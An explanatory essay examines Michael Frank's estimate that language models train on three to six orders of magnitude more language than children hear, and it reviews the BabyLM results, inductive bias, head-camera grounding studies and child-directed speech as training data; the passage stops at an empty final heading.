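# Frank's data gap between children and large language models, and what it implies for scaling

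## How Frank measured the gap

A large language model learns to produce text by processing an enormous collection of it, far more language than children need to learn to talk. The data gap is the ratio of the language a model trains on to the language a person has heard or read. Michael C. Frank, a Stanford psychologist who studies how children acquire language, estimated it at three to five orders of magnitude in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), a three-page article in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. This means a model takes in 1,000 to 100,000 words for every word a person hears or reads. Frank offered three possible reasons why people need so much less, without choosing among them: structure that infants are born with, the link between words and the things a child sees and touches, and the social setting in which children hear speech.

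Training a model starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set roughly at random. The program takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks), and predicts the next one. It compares its prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this hundreds of billions of times. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares it to sitting a baby in front of a web browser that shows random pages all day. Frank's count excludes later stages, such as training on people's ratings of the model's answers.

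Frank focused on in-context learning, a by-product of training models to predict text. After training on enough text, a model can do a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, with no further change to its parameters. In Frank's account, this ability appears only at very large scales of training data. Children do something similar from an early age. For example, a child can learn a new board game at school when someone explains the rules. The comparison therefore concerns sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

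### The arithmetic

Nobody has counted every word a person hears from birth to the age of twenty, so Frank multiplied a monthly rate by the number of months. His upper rate, which he calls a soft bound, is about a million words a month of speech from the people around the child. At that rate, a person hears 60 million words by their fifth birthday and 240 million by their twentieth, which Frank rounds to 200 million. Reading two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, adds somewhat over 10 million words a year, or 100 million to 230 million over 10 to 15 years. Frank's total for a literate twenty-year-old is 400 million words, or more for someone who reads constantly.

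The lower rate is a tenth of the upper one, 100,000 words a month, for children who grow up with little talk around them. It gives 6 million words by age five and, with no bonus for reading, about 30 million by age twenty. (Strictly 24 million. Frank rounded this total up and the other one down, which makes no difference at this scale.)

Frank used three figures for the language models' training data: 500 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), a trillion for DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022), and a leaked figure of 3.6 trillion for another industry model. Dividing each by the human totals gives the following ratios.

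| Person | Words heard or read | GPT-3 | Chinchilla | Leaked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literate adult of 20, upper bound | 400 million | 1,250 | 2,500 | 9,000 |
| Child of 5, upper bound | 60 million | 8,300 | 17,000 | 60,000 |
| Adult of 20, lower bound | 30 million | 17,000 | 33,000 | 120,000 |
| Child of 5, lower bound | 6 million | 83,000 | 170,000 | 600,000 |

The smallest ratio, 1,250, is just over three orders of magnitude. The ratio between Chinchilla and the low-input five-year-old, about 170,000, is just over five. Frank writes "four or five" orders in the summary of his article because it compares models only with children. He writes "three to five" under the graph because it runs to age twenty and includes adults who read. The graph shows only GPT-3 and Chinchilla. If it also showed the leaked model, the top of the range would be closer to six.

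### The human totals

Frank cites two sources for his upper rate. One, Dupoux's *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), pools four studies of infants hearing English, Spanish, Dutch or a Mayan language. The averages ranged from 9 to 18 million words a year in better-off urban homes and from 3 to 5 million in poorer urban homes and the Mayan community. Individual families varied more widely, from 0.46 million to 25.7 million.

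Frank's two rates are equivalent to 1.2 million and 12 million words per year. His upper bound is therefore closer to the average for a well-off family than to a maximum, and some children fall below his lower bound. Replacing his rates with those of the most extreme families would extend the range by a factor of only about 2.1 at the upper end and 2.6 at the lower, both less than half an order of magnitude.

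The highest and lowest numbers in the table are also the least reliable. One study reported hours, another words, and another only utterances, so Dupoux had to convert between them by assuming nine waking hours a day, 400 milliseconds a word and a fixed average utterance length. He advises treating the results very cautiously. For example, the top family's 25.7 million words a year correspond to 2,858 hours of speech. Nine waking hours a day add up to only 3,285 hours a year, so somebody would have to be talking for 87% of the time the child was awake.

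The sampling is also weak. Two of the groups in Dupoux's table come from a 1995 study by Betty Hart and Todd Risley, the origin of the claim that American children on welfare hear 30 million fewer words from their parents by age four than the children of professionals. According to *The education word gap emerges by 18 months*, a report on a later Australian study, Hart and Risley recorded 42 Kansas families, only six of them on welfare, for one hour a month each and extended the result in a straight line. A researcher was present during the recordings, so they may not resemble the rest of the month. Frank extrapolates much further, carrying the monthly rate on to age twenty, although none of the four studies followed a child past 36 months.

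For the lower rate, Frank cites *What Do North American Babies Hear* (Bergelson, Casillas and colleagues, 2019), in which children aged 3 to 20 months wore a small recorder for a whole day, so no visitor had to be present. Across 61 homes in four North American cities, the children heard on average 11.4 minutes per hour of speech that sounded directed at a child and 7.3 minutes of speech between adults. These averages come from selected stretches of conversation, and the researchers warn that their sampling cannot give raw rates over a day. Multiplying them out anyway, with Dupoux's waking hours and word length, would give about 760,000 words a month, which is near Frank's *upper* bound. The figure of 100,000 therefore needs other support, and it does match one entry in Dupoux's table, the welfare family with the least speech in Hart and Risley's sample.

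In an interview, Stanford Engineering's *The future of language learning*, Frank said that a million words a month covers everything within earshot, including parents discussing the credit card bill, and that the amount a baby could really learn from is quite different. Bergelson and colleagues found that 65% of the adult speech sounded child-directed, ranging from 17% to 100% across infants. Counting only child-directed speech would widen the gap by a factor of about 1.5 for the average child in their sample. It would widen the gap nearly sevenfold for the one Dutch child in Dupoux's table, who heard 9.3 million words a year but only 1.4 million addressed to the child.

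However, the count shouldn't leave out overheard speech altogether, because infants can learn words from it. Adults rarely speak to infants in the Tseltal Maya communities of southern Mexico. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, found that Tseltal infants still knew common nouns and greeting terms, the latter of which they could have learned only by overhearing. Frank's generous count looks safer, and it has the advantage of making the gap smaller.

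It is less clear which children belong at the bottom of the range. Older research tied low input to poverty, but Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues (2023), in *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents*, analysed more than 40,000 hours of day-long recordings from 12 countries and found that a mother's education did not explain how much adult talk her child heard. They counted vocalisations rather than words, so their data cannot improve the estimate of total words, but their finding suggests that poverty does not reliably identify the children who hear the least speech.

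Other researchers have used similar figures for childhood input. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a contest for models trained on small amounts of text, set limits of 10 million and 100 million words, which The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes as closer to what a child hears up to age 13. Frank's rates give 16 million to 156 million words by that age.

### The machine totals

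Frank counts the models' data in tokens but people's in words. A token averages roughly three quarters of an English word, so GPT-3's 500 billion tokens are about 375 billion words. Counting both in words lowers the ratio of GPT-3's data to a literate adult's from 1,250 to about 940.

The 500 billion is also the amount of text OpenAI collected, rather than the amount GPT-3 was trained on. OpenAI reported in 2020 that training processed about 300 billion tokens, repeating some parts of the collection several times and leaving much of the web text unused. That is about 225 billion words, roughly 560 times as many as the literate adult receives, so Frank's "at least three" orders of magnitude is slightly too high for this comparison. The same corrections barely affect the comparison with children, since GPT-3 still received about 37,000 times as many words as the low-input five-year-old.

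Newer models have made these adjustments out of date. Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, but Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in many languages, 72 times Frank's figure for GPT-3. In his 2025 talk *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, Frank widened his range to at least three to four orders of magnitude and sometimes as many as six. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives his group's most recent figures, which are 10 million to 100 million words for a child in early development and 1 trillion to 10 trillion for a modern model, a gap of four to six orders of magnitude.

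This growth doesn't show that models became less sample-efficient. Developers chose to train on more text, and the resulting models can do far more than GPT-3 could. The data gap measures how much language a model received, not how much it needed to match a five-year-old at something a five-year-old can do. The amount needed may be much smaller, and measuring it requires tests that both children and models can take.

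### Unequal tests

Frank notes that developers often evaluate models on complex reasoning tasks, while psychologists give children simple tasks with a great deal of support built in. Some of the apparent gap may come from this difference in testing. He asks for "synchronized evaluation" and for clear evidence that a model is solving the test problems and has not memorised them from its training data.

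Frank names two attempts to hold the task constant, so that a difference in scores reflects a difference between the learners. MEWL is a set of word-learning tasks in which the learner infers a new word's meaning from a few examples that combine words with images and leave the word's referent uncertain. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark compares human infants with machines on social cognition, the everyday understanding of what other agents are trying to do. This approach is difficult to extend because most experiments with young children involve more than language, which makes them hard to give to a model that handles only text.

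Frank expects a gap to remain even after fairer testing, because human adults pass most of the evaluations that developers set for language models, despite having encountered far less language. The claim that adults pass most evaluations is less true now, since developers use many tests that most adults would fail. But his argument requires only some demanding tasks at which both people and models succeed. There are many such tasks, and adults succeed at them after encountering at most a few hundred million words.

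Another way to approach the question is to train a model on only as much language as a child receives. Frank asserted in 2023 that models trained on human-like amounts produce incoherent "autocomplete" at best and show no in-context learning, though he cited no experiment. He repeated the point in August 2026, telling *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers begin producing recognisable sentences after 10 to 30 million words, whereas if you train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on 30 million, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid" (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

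Feng and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with less data. They trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 2.8 million tokens of transcribed speech, recorded in the homes of 20 English-speaking families. Given pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, the model favoured the grammatical one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 50% on a test of basic world knowledge, no better than guessing. How badly this compares with a child depends on which of Frank's bounds one uses. A child hears that much speech in under three months at his upper rate, long before anyone could test its grammar, and in about two years at his lower rate, by which age many children are putting words together.

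## Innate structure and learning biases

Frank's first explanation for the data gap is that evolution shaped the human mind before the child heard a word. Some psychologists think infants have "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events from birth, such as the expectation that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa. Others think infants start without this knowledge but with what Frank calls architectural constraints, meaning that their brains are organised so that the knowledge forms after very little experience. He suggests that either head start might consist of particular patterns of connection in the brain and could greatly reduce the experience a child needs before reasoning about new things, though he doesn't estimate by how much.

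### How a bias saves data

Core knowledge and architectural constraints are both forms of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others before it sees any data. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. A learner must work out a rule from labelled sentences. "The big dog barked" is labelled 1 and "A dog barked" is labelled 0. The labels could mark whether a sentence contains the word "the" or whether it contains an adjective. A learner with no preference between these rules needs another labelled sentence, such as "A big dog barked", to decide. A learner with a bias towards grammatical rules chooses the adjective rule straight away.

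The saving grows quickly as sentences get more complicated. With ten yes-or-no properties, there are 1,024 kinds of sentence. A learner with no bias has to see a label for every kind, because knowing one label doesn't help predict another. A learner who assumes that the rule depends on a single property has only 20 rules to choose from (each of the ten properties, present or absent), and each well-chosen sentence eliminates about half of the remaining rules. This learner needs only five sentences, more than two orders of magnitude fewer. But if the true rule combines two properties, this learner will never find it, however much data it gets.

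### The poverty of the stimulus

Noam Chomsky applied this reasoning to grammar in the 1960s. English speakers turn "The dog can swim" into "Can the dog swim?" A child who hears this could conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front, or that the main clause's auxiliary does. The two rules give different results only for more complex sentences. For "The dog that is barking can swim", moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking can swim?" The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is that children hear too little to rule out wrong grammars like this one, yet reliably learn the right one, so something innate must limit the grammars they consider. In Chomsky's version, these limits are specific to language, and he calls them Universal Grammar.

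Language models learn a great deal of grammar without having any built in. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that their success with a "relatively unconstrained" architecture refutes Chomsky's approach. He also expected training on small datasets to keep improving. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), Kodner, Payne and Heinz replied that the models' success depends on inhuman amounts of text. By their figures, a child hears at most ten million tokens a year and at around age three typically knows fewer than 1,000 words, but already produces mostly grammatical sentences.

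Kodner and colleagues also argue that neural networks have constraints. They cite a 2020 experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni, who trained several kinds of network on a small dataset that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, apparently inferred the hierarchical rule, while convolutional networks inferred the linear one. Because the networks were trained on the same data, their different preferences must have come from their architectures. Computational learning theory also shows that no learner can acquire every computable rule from arbitrary examples with feasible amounts of time and data. Kodner and colleagues argue that if a model ever learns language from a child's input, it will be because it has the right constraints.

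I think this establishes less than they want.

The theory shows that learning from little data requires some bias, but not that the bias must be specific to language. Kodner and colleagues ask what such biases would be, if not some form of Universal Grammar. The biases could be general, such as a preference for nested structure, which would also help with music or planning a journey. The transformer's bias also appears to be general, since engineers use the same architecture for images.

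### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge is the best test so far of how much architecture can substitute for data. It fixes the amount of text at 10 million or 100 million words and lets researchers vary the model and the training method. Frank recommended this design in his article, though he worried that even the best architecture might fail without coherent, interactive dialogue to learn from.

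For the first round, in 2023, the organisers supplied a corpus in which 56% of the words came from transcribed or scripted speech. Film subtitles made up 31% of the corpus, and speech to children only 5%. They received 162 models and scored them mainly on three tests:

- BLiMP has 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model is right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.
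- GLUE covers broader language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Models get some extra training on each task first.
- MSGS measures inductive bias with ambiguous rules like the one about the barking dog. A score of 1 means a model always chose the grammatical rule, and −1 that it always chose the surface rule.

ELC-BERT, from Charpentier and Samuel, won both size categories. Like other BERT models, it learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Each of its layers takes a combination of the outputs of all earlier layers as its input. The overall score in the table also includes a supplement to BLiMP.

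| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Best baseline | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Best baseline | 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

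ELC-BERT beat Llama 2, Meta's 2023 large language model, overall with roughly 1/15,000 as much training text. Most of its lead came from the MSGS benchmark, where it relied on grammatical rules more consistently. It scored lower on GLUE, even though it had extra training on each task and Llama 2 had only examples in its prompt.

ELC-BERT did better with 10 million words than the baseline did with 100 million, so on these tests a better design made up for at least a tenfold difference in data. However, the first two rounds did not limit how many times a model could train on the same text, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported that performance correlated strongly with the amount of computation. Some of the apparent gain from better designs may have come from more repetition.

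The third round, in 2025, limited models to roughly ten passes through the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) used the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, as a baseline. GPT-BERT learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. Its best version averaged 57.3 on the language tasks with 10 million words, while a plain GPT-2 averaged 55.4 with 100 million. GPT-BERT therefore still did better with a tenth of the data when both models got ten passes, although the organisers trained GPT-2 "naively", and careful tuning might have narrowed the difference.

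No new entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT. The winner on language tasks, a diffusion model called Simple Diffusion, scored 58.4 against 63.0 for the best GPT-BERT. In the 10-million-word track, a system that focused on the hidden words it found hardest to predict scored 58.3, one point above the baseline. So progress slowed in the third round after large gains in the first two, at least among the teams that entered.

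Across the rounds, changes to the architecture and the training objective helped most. Curriculum learning, which orders the text from easy to hard, was the most popular idea but mostly failed. The Transmitter describes one exception from 2024, in which the team didn't reorder the text but changed which words the model had to fill in, starting with nouns and verbs and adding other parts of speech later.

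### Grammar, meaning and reasoning

These results mostly concern grammar. On BLiMP, GPT-BERT reached 86% after training on 100 million words, while individual people agree with the test's answers about 89% of the time. World knowledge was much harder to learn from the same text. In the 2025 round, scores on a test of basic world knowledge were only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, much like the result Feng and colleagues got with far less data. Askari and colleagues tested the conventions of cooperative conversation, such as giving neither too much nor too little information, and models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

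One plausible reason is that almost every sentence contains evidence about grammar, whereas people seldom say that a dropped cup falls, which a child can learn by dropping one.

The BabyLM rounds also support Frank's claim that models show no in-context learning after a human-sized amount of text. When the organisers gave their 2023 baselines tasks with instructions or examples alone, the models often scored no better than chance. Charpentier and colleagues tried again in 2025 and concluded that the data were too limited for robust in-context learning. They cite earlier research that found the internal circuits responsible for it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for the 2026 round, still lists this as an open problem. Better architectures have therefore not yet closed the gap in the comparison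 Frank cares most about.

### What BabyLM implies about infants

Even the grammar scores may overstate what the models know. Kodner and colleagues inspected the BLiMP pairs meant to test agreement between a verb and a distant subject. In two thirds of them, the subject was right next to the verb. In the rest, another noun came between them, but the subject was always the first noun in the sentence. A model could therefore get every pair right by matching the verb to the first noun, without any grasp of sentence structure.

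Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared results from BabyLM and related studies and found that scores drop on the constructions used in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. On PoSH-Bench, a test of such constructions, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It did barely better than chance on forming questions, such as asking whether a dog that is barking can swim, and raising the training data to 50 million words didn't help. Bazin and colleagues estimate that children have heard roughly 50 million words by about age five, when they reach adult-like syntax.

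They also question how closely the training resembles childhood. A child hears each sentence once, while a model may go through it ten times. BERT-family models, which score best, use the words after a gap as well as those before it, and are not designed to produce sentences. The winning 2024 entry took a third of its text from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model, so some of what it learned may have come indirectly from far more than 100 million words.

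Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from speech addressed to children. GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of this speech or of Wikipedia. The researchers take this as a sign that models and infants learn in different ways. That inference is weaker than their others because, as they acknowledge, children in some communities hear little speech addressed to them and still learn to talk.

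They conclude overall that the models neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor prove that Universal Grammar is necessary, which seems right. A network without an innate grammar can learn most common English constructions from as many words of text as a child hears, which is more than many linguists once expected. But nobody has shown that it can learn the rare constructions the argument depends on. Larger models don't settle the matter either. *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models* reports that three GPT-style models failed to reproduce a pattern in how people process long questions, which linguists attribute to hidden steps in sentence structure.

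### Installing a bias before training

If evolution gave children a useful learning bias, researchers might be able to give a network one too. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) did this with a Bayesian model, whose biases are written explicitly as probabilities. They sampled many artificial languages from these probabilities and trained a network on them, so that it acquired the biases before it was trained on any English. The network could then learn formal patterns from a few examples, as the Bayesian model can, and parts of English syntax from ordinary sentences.

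Lee and colleagues (2026) generated training sequences with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a local rule. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so a model could predict the next token only by inferring the rule from earlier tokens. They discarded sequences that were too simple or too chaotic. They first trained a model on about 160 million tokens of this data, then trained it normally on web text, mathematics or code. Compared with a model that started from scratch, it reached up to about 6% lower perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) and converged 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. It also did better than a model that had started with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text.

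Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the model's attention layers, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones. The model had apparently learned a general tendency to infer rules from context. This shows that a bias useful for language need not come from language. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to BabyLM, training on structured data such as piano pieces before text in English, Dutch and Chinese.

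The effect is small compared with the data gap, though. If converging 1.6 times faster means needing 1.6 times less text, the saving is about a fifth of an order of magnitude, out of a gap of four to six orders.

### Evolution as pretraining

Some people respond to the comparison by arguing that humans were pretrained too, by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small to hold the result. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. The true figure is lower, which strengthens his objection. The genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes. That is about one bit for every 16,000 of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections.

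This rules out the idea that children inherit something like a trained network, with each connection already set, but they could still inherit a strong bias, because a bias can be compact. The program that defines a transformer is tiny compared with its trained parameters, and the changes that made ELC-BERT better than the baseline would take little space to write down. A genome could likewise specify how brain regions connect, how connections change with experience, and what an infant finds rewarding, such as faces or novelty. Patel accepts much of this. He thinks evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning, while the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

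On that view, evolution helps explain the gap, but the comparison is still fair. People would still be learning far more from each word than current models do, partly because of their inherited learning rules.

### Experienced people and untrained networks

Another objection is that many comparisons are between an experienced person and a network with no prior training. A teenager may learn to drive in 20 hours, but only after about 16 years of seeing, moving and watching other people drive.

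Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such experience matters by removing the cues people normally rely on from a simple platform game. For instance, they replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks and hid which surfaces a player could stand on. When they masked the main object-related cues together, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising moves. An artificial agent tested on a smaller game was largely unaffected by losing most of these cues, because it had never used them.

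Prior knowledge therefore made at least a tenfold difference in this game, and probably more, because the players still had ordinary vision and a general sense of how objects behave. The experiment can't separate what people inherit from what they learn. People have to learn what keys and ladders are for, but their expectation that things fall might be partly innate.

Patel answers that the gap remains even after the network has gained experience of its own. He claims that, even counting all 16 years of the teenager's life, self-driving systems have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. He also argues that even after pretraining, language models need far more data than people to learn each new skill. By his account, AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and a model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times during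 training, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

This is a reasonable point, but the evidence for it is loose. Patel relies on job advertisements and the revenue of data suppliers rather than a measured comparison. The companies also want a model that can do a job reliably for millions of customers, which is more than a single trainee has to learn. And he leaves out cases where models learn quickly. Through in-context learning, a pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. It turns a little practice into a lasting skill less efficiently.

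The objection that comparisons with models ignore people's earlier experience is weaker for language than for driving or games, because Frank's totals count every word from birth. However, they don't include what children have seen, touched and done before understanding their first words.

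## Sensory grounding and social interaction

Frank's second explanation for the data gap is that sensory experience makes each word more informative. A child who hears "cup" while holding one can connect the word to the thing, which is called grounding. A model trained only on text has to infer what a cup is from other words.

His third explanation is that children hear language in conversation. Adults often simplify their speech to a child and respond to what the child does, whereas a model in pretraining predicts text and can't interact with its sources.

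Researchers can test both ideas by training matched models. If sensory grounding reduces the amount of language a learner needs, a model trained on words with pictures should need far fewer words than one trained on words alone. If conversation matters, speech to children, or practice with a partner who responds, should produce a better model than the same number of words from other sources. The reduction would have to be large to explain the gap, because a tenfold reduction closes only one of its four to six orders of magnitude.

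### Learning words from a head camera

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, according to PsyPost's *AI autonomously learns language through the experience of a single child* (2024). The model turned each frame and utterance into a list of numbers, and training adjusted the model so that a frame and an utterance from the same moment got similar lists. Given a word and four pictures, the model chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

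A fairly general learner can connect some words to objects using a small part of one child's experience. But the test covered only 22 categories, and its pictures came from the same child's recordings, so the model mostly had to recognise this child's ball rather than balls in general. The experiment also did not measure whether the pictures reduced the amount of language the model needed.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), including Frank and Dupoux, used more video and a harder test. They trained two models on 863 hours from BabyView, a collection of head-camera recordings from 31 children. One model matches pictures to words, as Vong's did, and the other writes captions. They then repeated the training on similar amounts of adult head-camera video, instructional video and captioned photographs. The test covered nouns, adjectives and simple sentences, using words from each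 model's own training data. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The models learned almost nothing from the children's video, apparently because people seldom describe what a child is looking at. Lin and colleagues measured this by checking how much better an utterance fitted its own frame than a random one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Captioned photographs scored 0.92 and the children's video scored 0.01. When the researchers mismatched all the captions and photographs, the matching model's performance fell to chance.

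When only three quarters of the captions were mismatched, though, the model still scored 61%, so these models can learn from very noisy captions as long as some are literal descriptions. Either far less than a quarter of what children hear is that literal, or the useful links between what they hear and see take a form the models can't use, such as a parent naming a toy the child looked at ten seconds ago.

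The same researchers also made the comparison most relevant to the data gap, testing the language part of each model before and after training it with pictures. With the children's video, its score fell from 72.4% to 71.4% in the matching model and from 58.8% to 54.6% in the captioning model. This is weak evidence against grounding, because these models hadn't learned to connect words to sights and so couldn't benefit from them. The captioned photographs provide stronger evidence, because the models did learn the connection, yet the language score barely changed in one (76.2% to 76.4%) and dropped in the other.

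Better-designed models may learn more from the same video. Lin and colleagues suggest models that track what people refer to over time, follow gaze and pointing, and act on objects. Frank and others reported earlier in 2026 that a model designed to learn how objects affect one another picked up their dynamics much more effectively from such recordings, although this is a gain in understanding scenes, not language.

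### Learning words from sound alone

In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) instead left vision out. They recorded 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day through most of a child's first thousand days, and have analysed eight of the homes so far. A speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud without background noise, and the researchers trained a separate model for each child on this speech, in order. Each model learned to divide the sound into short units and predict the next one.

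After two years of one girl's input, the units corresponded to 38 of the 39 English speech sounds the researchers looked for. The model could also predict the sounds of nearly all 649 words on a standard checklist of what young children understand. Across the eight children, the models' vocabulary growth was off by an average of 22 days.

That match is less impressive than it looks. It is partly built in, because the researchers set each model's training schedule using the ages at which that child understood 50 words and about half the checklist. The vocabulary measures also differ, since parents ticked a word when their child understood it, whereas the model only had to predict how the word sounds.

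The model's need for repetition is the finding most relevant to the data gap. The model received about 10 million words a year, close to Frank's upper rate, but learned few words if it was trained on each day's speech only once. It needed the equivalent of 25 to 30 passes a day, most of them replays of earlier days. The researchers compare these replays to the way sleeping brains reactivate memories. Nobody has measured whether children replay speech on that scale, but if they do, they process more than ten times as much language as they hear.

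### Counting sensory data in tokens

Another sensory explanation for the gap counts what the senses take in as data. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in 2024. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, for a total of roughly 1,150 trillion bytes. A large language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, receives 20 trillion bytes. By this count, the child has taken in over 50 times as much data as the model, which reverses the gap. At two bytes per token, the child's visual input equals about 580 trillion tokens, 16 times the training set of Qwen3.

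But most of those bytes are redundant. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 1.2 gigabytes by this count and learns very little. The 863 hours of BabyView video would equal about 31 trillion tokens, nearly as much as Qwen3's training set, but Lin's models trained on it performed close to chance. This comparison is rough, because a camera and a small model discard much of what an eye would pass on. Text is much denser, because people have already selected what was worth saying.

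Blind people are a better test, since blindness removes nearly everything LeCun counted. People blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence and fluent language, without hearing thousands of times more speech than sighted people. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024) compared 40 young blind children, whose average age was 24 months, with several thousand sighted ones. The blind children's vocabularies were about half a year behind on average, with much the same mix of words. A blind two-year-old with the vocabulary of a sighted 18-month-old has heard about a third more speech than that child, or about an eighth of an order of magnitude.

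Deafblind people receive even less sensory input. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, began learning language at six from words spelled into her palm, and later graduated from college. Her case is weaker evidence than people sometimes assume, because she could see and hear as a baby.

These cases rule out the volume of sensory data, and vision in particular, as the main reason people need so little language. They don't show that people could learn without any grounding. Blind and deafblind children still touch things, move around and notice the effects of their actions. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl who had learned "look" as something done by touch, and who raised her hands when told to "look up". A small amount of the right experience could be enough, and counting bytes wouldn't reveal that.

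### Speech to children as training data

If adults adjust their speech to what a child can learn next, transcripts of that speech should make unusually good training text. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) tested this in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, using 29 million words from CHILDES, an archive of conversations with children. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on these transcripts and on equal amounts of four other kinds of text, including TinyDialogues, a set of conversations with children that GPT-4 generated.

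They tested each model's grammar with Zorro, a test like BLiMP but with simpler words, on which guessing scores 50%. They also measured how closely each model's word similarities matched people's ratings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Training text | GPT-2, grammar | GPT-2, word similarity | RoBERTa, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech with children | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% |
| Synthetic dialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% |
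| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% |
| Film and TV subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% |

Real speech with children was never the best training data and was usually the worst, but how far it lagged depended on the model and the test. GPT-2 did as well on grammar when trained on this speech as when trained on the synthetic dialogues, and did clearly worse only on word meaning.

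The order of the conversations made no clear difference either. GPT-2 scored 75.6% when the researchers presented them from the youngest child to the oldest, and 77.6% when they reversed the order. The researchers conclude that children's advantage probably comes from how children learn rather than from better data.

That conclusion is reasonable for the words alone, but a transcript leaves out tone of voice, gestures and the object under discussion, which may be what makes the speech useful to a child. The synthetic dialogues also had an unfair advantage because a much larger model generated them.

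*Baby Scale* (Feng and colleagues) trained models on home recordings and examined whether some homes provide better data than others. GPT-2 scored 67% on grammar when trained on all 20 families together, while models trained on one family averaged 55%. Most of this difference probably came from the quantity of data, because the average family supplied only 142,000 tokens. With about 730,000 tokens each, a model trained on one family scored 58% and a model trained on all 20 scored 57%.

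But scores didn't depend only on the quantity of data. They varied between families, and features of the conversation and the distribution of words helped predict them. Feng and colleagues note that these features broadly match what psychologists associate with good input for children.

A follow-up in October 2026 controlled the amount of data more strictly. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained 144 small models, each on 100,000 words from one of 16 children's homes. Every child's models predicted new speech from that child's home better than speech from other homes. About 95% of this advantage came from the 6% of tested words that were missing from the training text, such as names and household terms. A program that only counts short runs of words reproduced most of the pattern. The homes differed mainly in vocabulary, with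 no sign that models learned grammar better from some homes than from others.

Mixing speech from up to 18 children, while keeping the total at 100,000 words, improved predictions for the group as a whole but did not clearly improve grammar. This is very little language, which a child hears in about three days at Frank's upper rate and in a month at his lower one, so the quality of the input could still matter more later on.

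### Conversation and feedback

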